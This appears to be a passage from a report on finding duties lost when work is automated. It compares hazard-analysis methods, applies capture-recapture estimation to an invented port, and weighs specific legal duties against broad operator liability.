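Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Validity of Prospective Hazard Analysis Methods*, compared two hazard-finding methods at a clinic for patients taking drugs that prevent blood clots. In one workshop, staff answered structured "what if" questions. In another on the same day, they went through the clinic's work step by step and listed how each step could fail. The "what if" workshop produced 61 risks and the step-by-step workshop 72. Fewer than half the risks on either list were also on the other. Neither list overlapped much with the risks already known from staff interviews and investigations of past incidents.

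What a method finds can depend as much on who applies it as on which method they use. In *Is Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Reliable?* (2009), Shebl, Franklin and Barber asked two groups of hospital staff to apply the same step-by-step method to the use of two antibiotics. One group listed 50 possible failures and the other 58, but only about 17% appeared on both lists.

Leveson and Thomas's handbook reports that in comparisons STPA, the method that starts from losses and examines control actions, found everything that older methods found and more. It says that in some cases the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found its cause. Hiding a real accident from the analysts is a good test because the right answer doesn't depend on what another team noticed. But Leveson developed STPA and has an interest in the result.

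Sulaman and colleagues (2019) found a smaller difference between methods in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods*, which applied STPA and a step-by-step failure analysis (FMEA) to a collision-avoidance system for cars. The failure analysis found more hazards from broken components, and STPA found more hazards involving the system as a whole. The two methods found similar numbers of software errors and harmful interactions between components.

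All these studies counted hazards, not missing duties. Missing duties are probably harder to find, because an analyst has to notice that both a task and a rule are absent.

### Estimating what nobody found

When two searches find few of the same things, there is probably much more to find. *Capture-recapture* uses the overlap to estimate the total. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch is marked, they estimate that the first batch was a tenth of all the fish.

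Eick, Loader and colleagues (1992) applied the idea to software in *Estimating Software Fault Content Before Coding*. Several reviewers inspect the same document separately, and the faults take the place of the fish. For two searches, the estimate is:

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers found by each search, m is the number found by both, and N is the estimated total.

Suppose a text audit of an invented port finds 30 voids. Incident mining finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The calculation goes as follows:

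1. The audit found 12 of the 20 voids known from incidents, or 60%.
2. If it also found 60% of all the voids, the total is 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50.
3. Together, the methods found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38.
4. About 12 voids therefore remain unseen.

Even if the method's assumptions hold, the estimate is imprecise with counts this small. The usual 95% range runs from the 38 duties already found to about 61. The estimate also depends on how the analyst matches the lists. If two of the 12 matching pairs actually describe different duties, the overlap falls to 10 and the estimate rises to 60.

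The most important assumption is that the searches are independent, so that a void found by one is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Suppose the port has 100 voids. An independent audit that found 30 of them should find about six of the 20 known from incidents. But some voids are so conspicuous that both methods find them. If this raises the overlap to 12, the formula gives a total of 50, and the analyst would think that 12 voids were left to find when there were really 62.

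Both methods may be unable to find some duties, such as the conversations during cruise flight that junior pilots learn from. The estimate leaves out such duties, however many there are, because they don't affect any of the numbers in the formula.

The formula can also overestimate the total. If the two methods search such different places that both find only three of the same voids, the formula gives 200, which could be far too high.

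Software research suggests that underestimates are more common. In *Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections After 10 Years Research*, Petersson, Thelin and colleagues (2004) found that most estimators underestimated the number of faults. They recommended using at least four reviewers and a model that allows some faults to be easier to find than others. Someone looking for voids could use several methods and separate teams.

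The lists from the clinic's two workshops had at most 30 risks in common, so the formula gives a total of at least 146 risks, including at least 43 that neither workshop found. This is only a rough guide because the workshops were not independent, but it is still a good reason to keep searching. A large overlap would be less informative, because two teams can produce similar lists and still miss the same risks.

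### The methods compared

Nobody seems to have run all the methods in the table on one role, so the costs are rough judgements based on the examples in earlier sections.

| Method | What it needs | What it finds first | What it cannot see | Cost | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text audit | The rules and a clear description of the machine | Conflicts and unclear rules | Duties that left no trace in the text | High for a large rule book; the US nuclear audit covered more than 500 guides | Before automation, and after major rule changes |
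| Functional decomposition | Experienced workers and a skilled interviewer | Tasks hidden inside broad job descriptions | Habits that nobody mentions or observes | Moderate; workshops, interviews and desk work | While people still do the job |
| Inventory of legal duties | Lawyers and all the laws about one role | Duties that assume a person is present | Work that no law names | High with public consultation; the aviation review took three years | Before drafting a new law |
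| Experiments | A simulator and people willing to take part | Delays and mistakes that a colleague would have caught | Rare events and slow losses of skill | High for each hour studied | Before removing the person |
| Incident mining | Detailed reports and the rules in force at the time | Neglected tasks that disrupt other people | Harm that nobody notices or reports | Low for each report, but the harm has often already happened | During service; earlier for crewed near misses and rescues |
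| Red-team scoping | A former worker and a referee who knows the rules | Lawful ways to cause harm | Harms that nobody on the team imagines | Low; a small team for a day or two | At any stage, and again after each new rule |

### Specific duties or one responsible operator

When lawmakers find a void, they can write a specific duty to fill it, or they can make one operator broadly responsible for safety and let that operator work out the necessary tasks.

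When a duty is specific, engineers know what to build and inspectors know what to check. For example, a surveyor can test whether an unanswered fire alarm sets off a second one. Operators can also find out, before anyone is hurt, what the law requires.

Lawmakers can write specific duties only for voids that somebody has found. At the invented port, they could cover the 38 known voids, but at least 12 others would remain if the estimate were correct. A company may also meet the wording of a new rule without doing the work that people used to do, as market makers could after the ban on stub quotes.

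Broad responsibility can cover voids that nobody has found yet. An operator usually knows more about its machine than a regulator does, and if it has to pay for any harm, it has a reason to keep looking for missing tasks. This is the strongest argument for moving most of a pilot's duties to the operator when a flight has no pilot, as the Law Commission prefers.

The economist Steven Shavell analysed a similar choice in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Making a company pay for the harm it causes works well when the company understands the risks better than the regulator does, but badly when the company could not afford to pay or would probably never be sued. Shavell concluded that using both liability and regulation is often best.

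By this reasoning, broad responsibility suits an autonomous passenger flight with a well-insured operator, because an injured passenger would know whom to sue. It is less suitable for robotaxis that hold up fire engines. The owner of a burnt house would struggle to prove that the house would have been saved without a three-minute delay, so the company might never pay. A specific duty to move the car quickly would be easier to enforce.

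Broad responsibility for harm, like negligence law, leaves out many duties to help strangers. It would give a shipowner a good reason to buy equipment that prevents collisions, but little reason to buy a camera that can pick out a person half a mile away. Lawmakers who want crewless ships to detect people in the water will have to require it explicitly.
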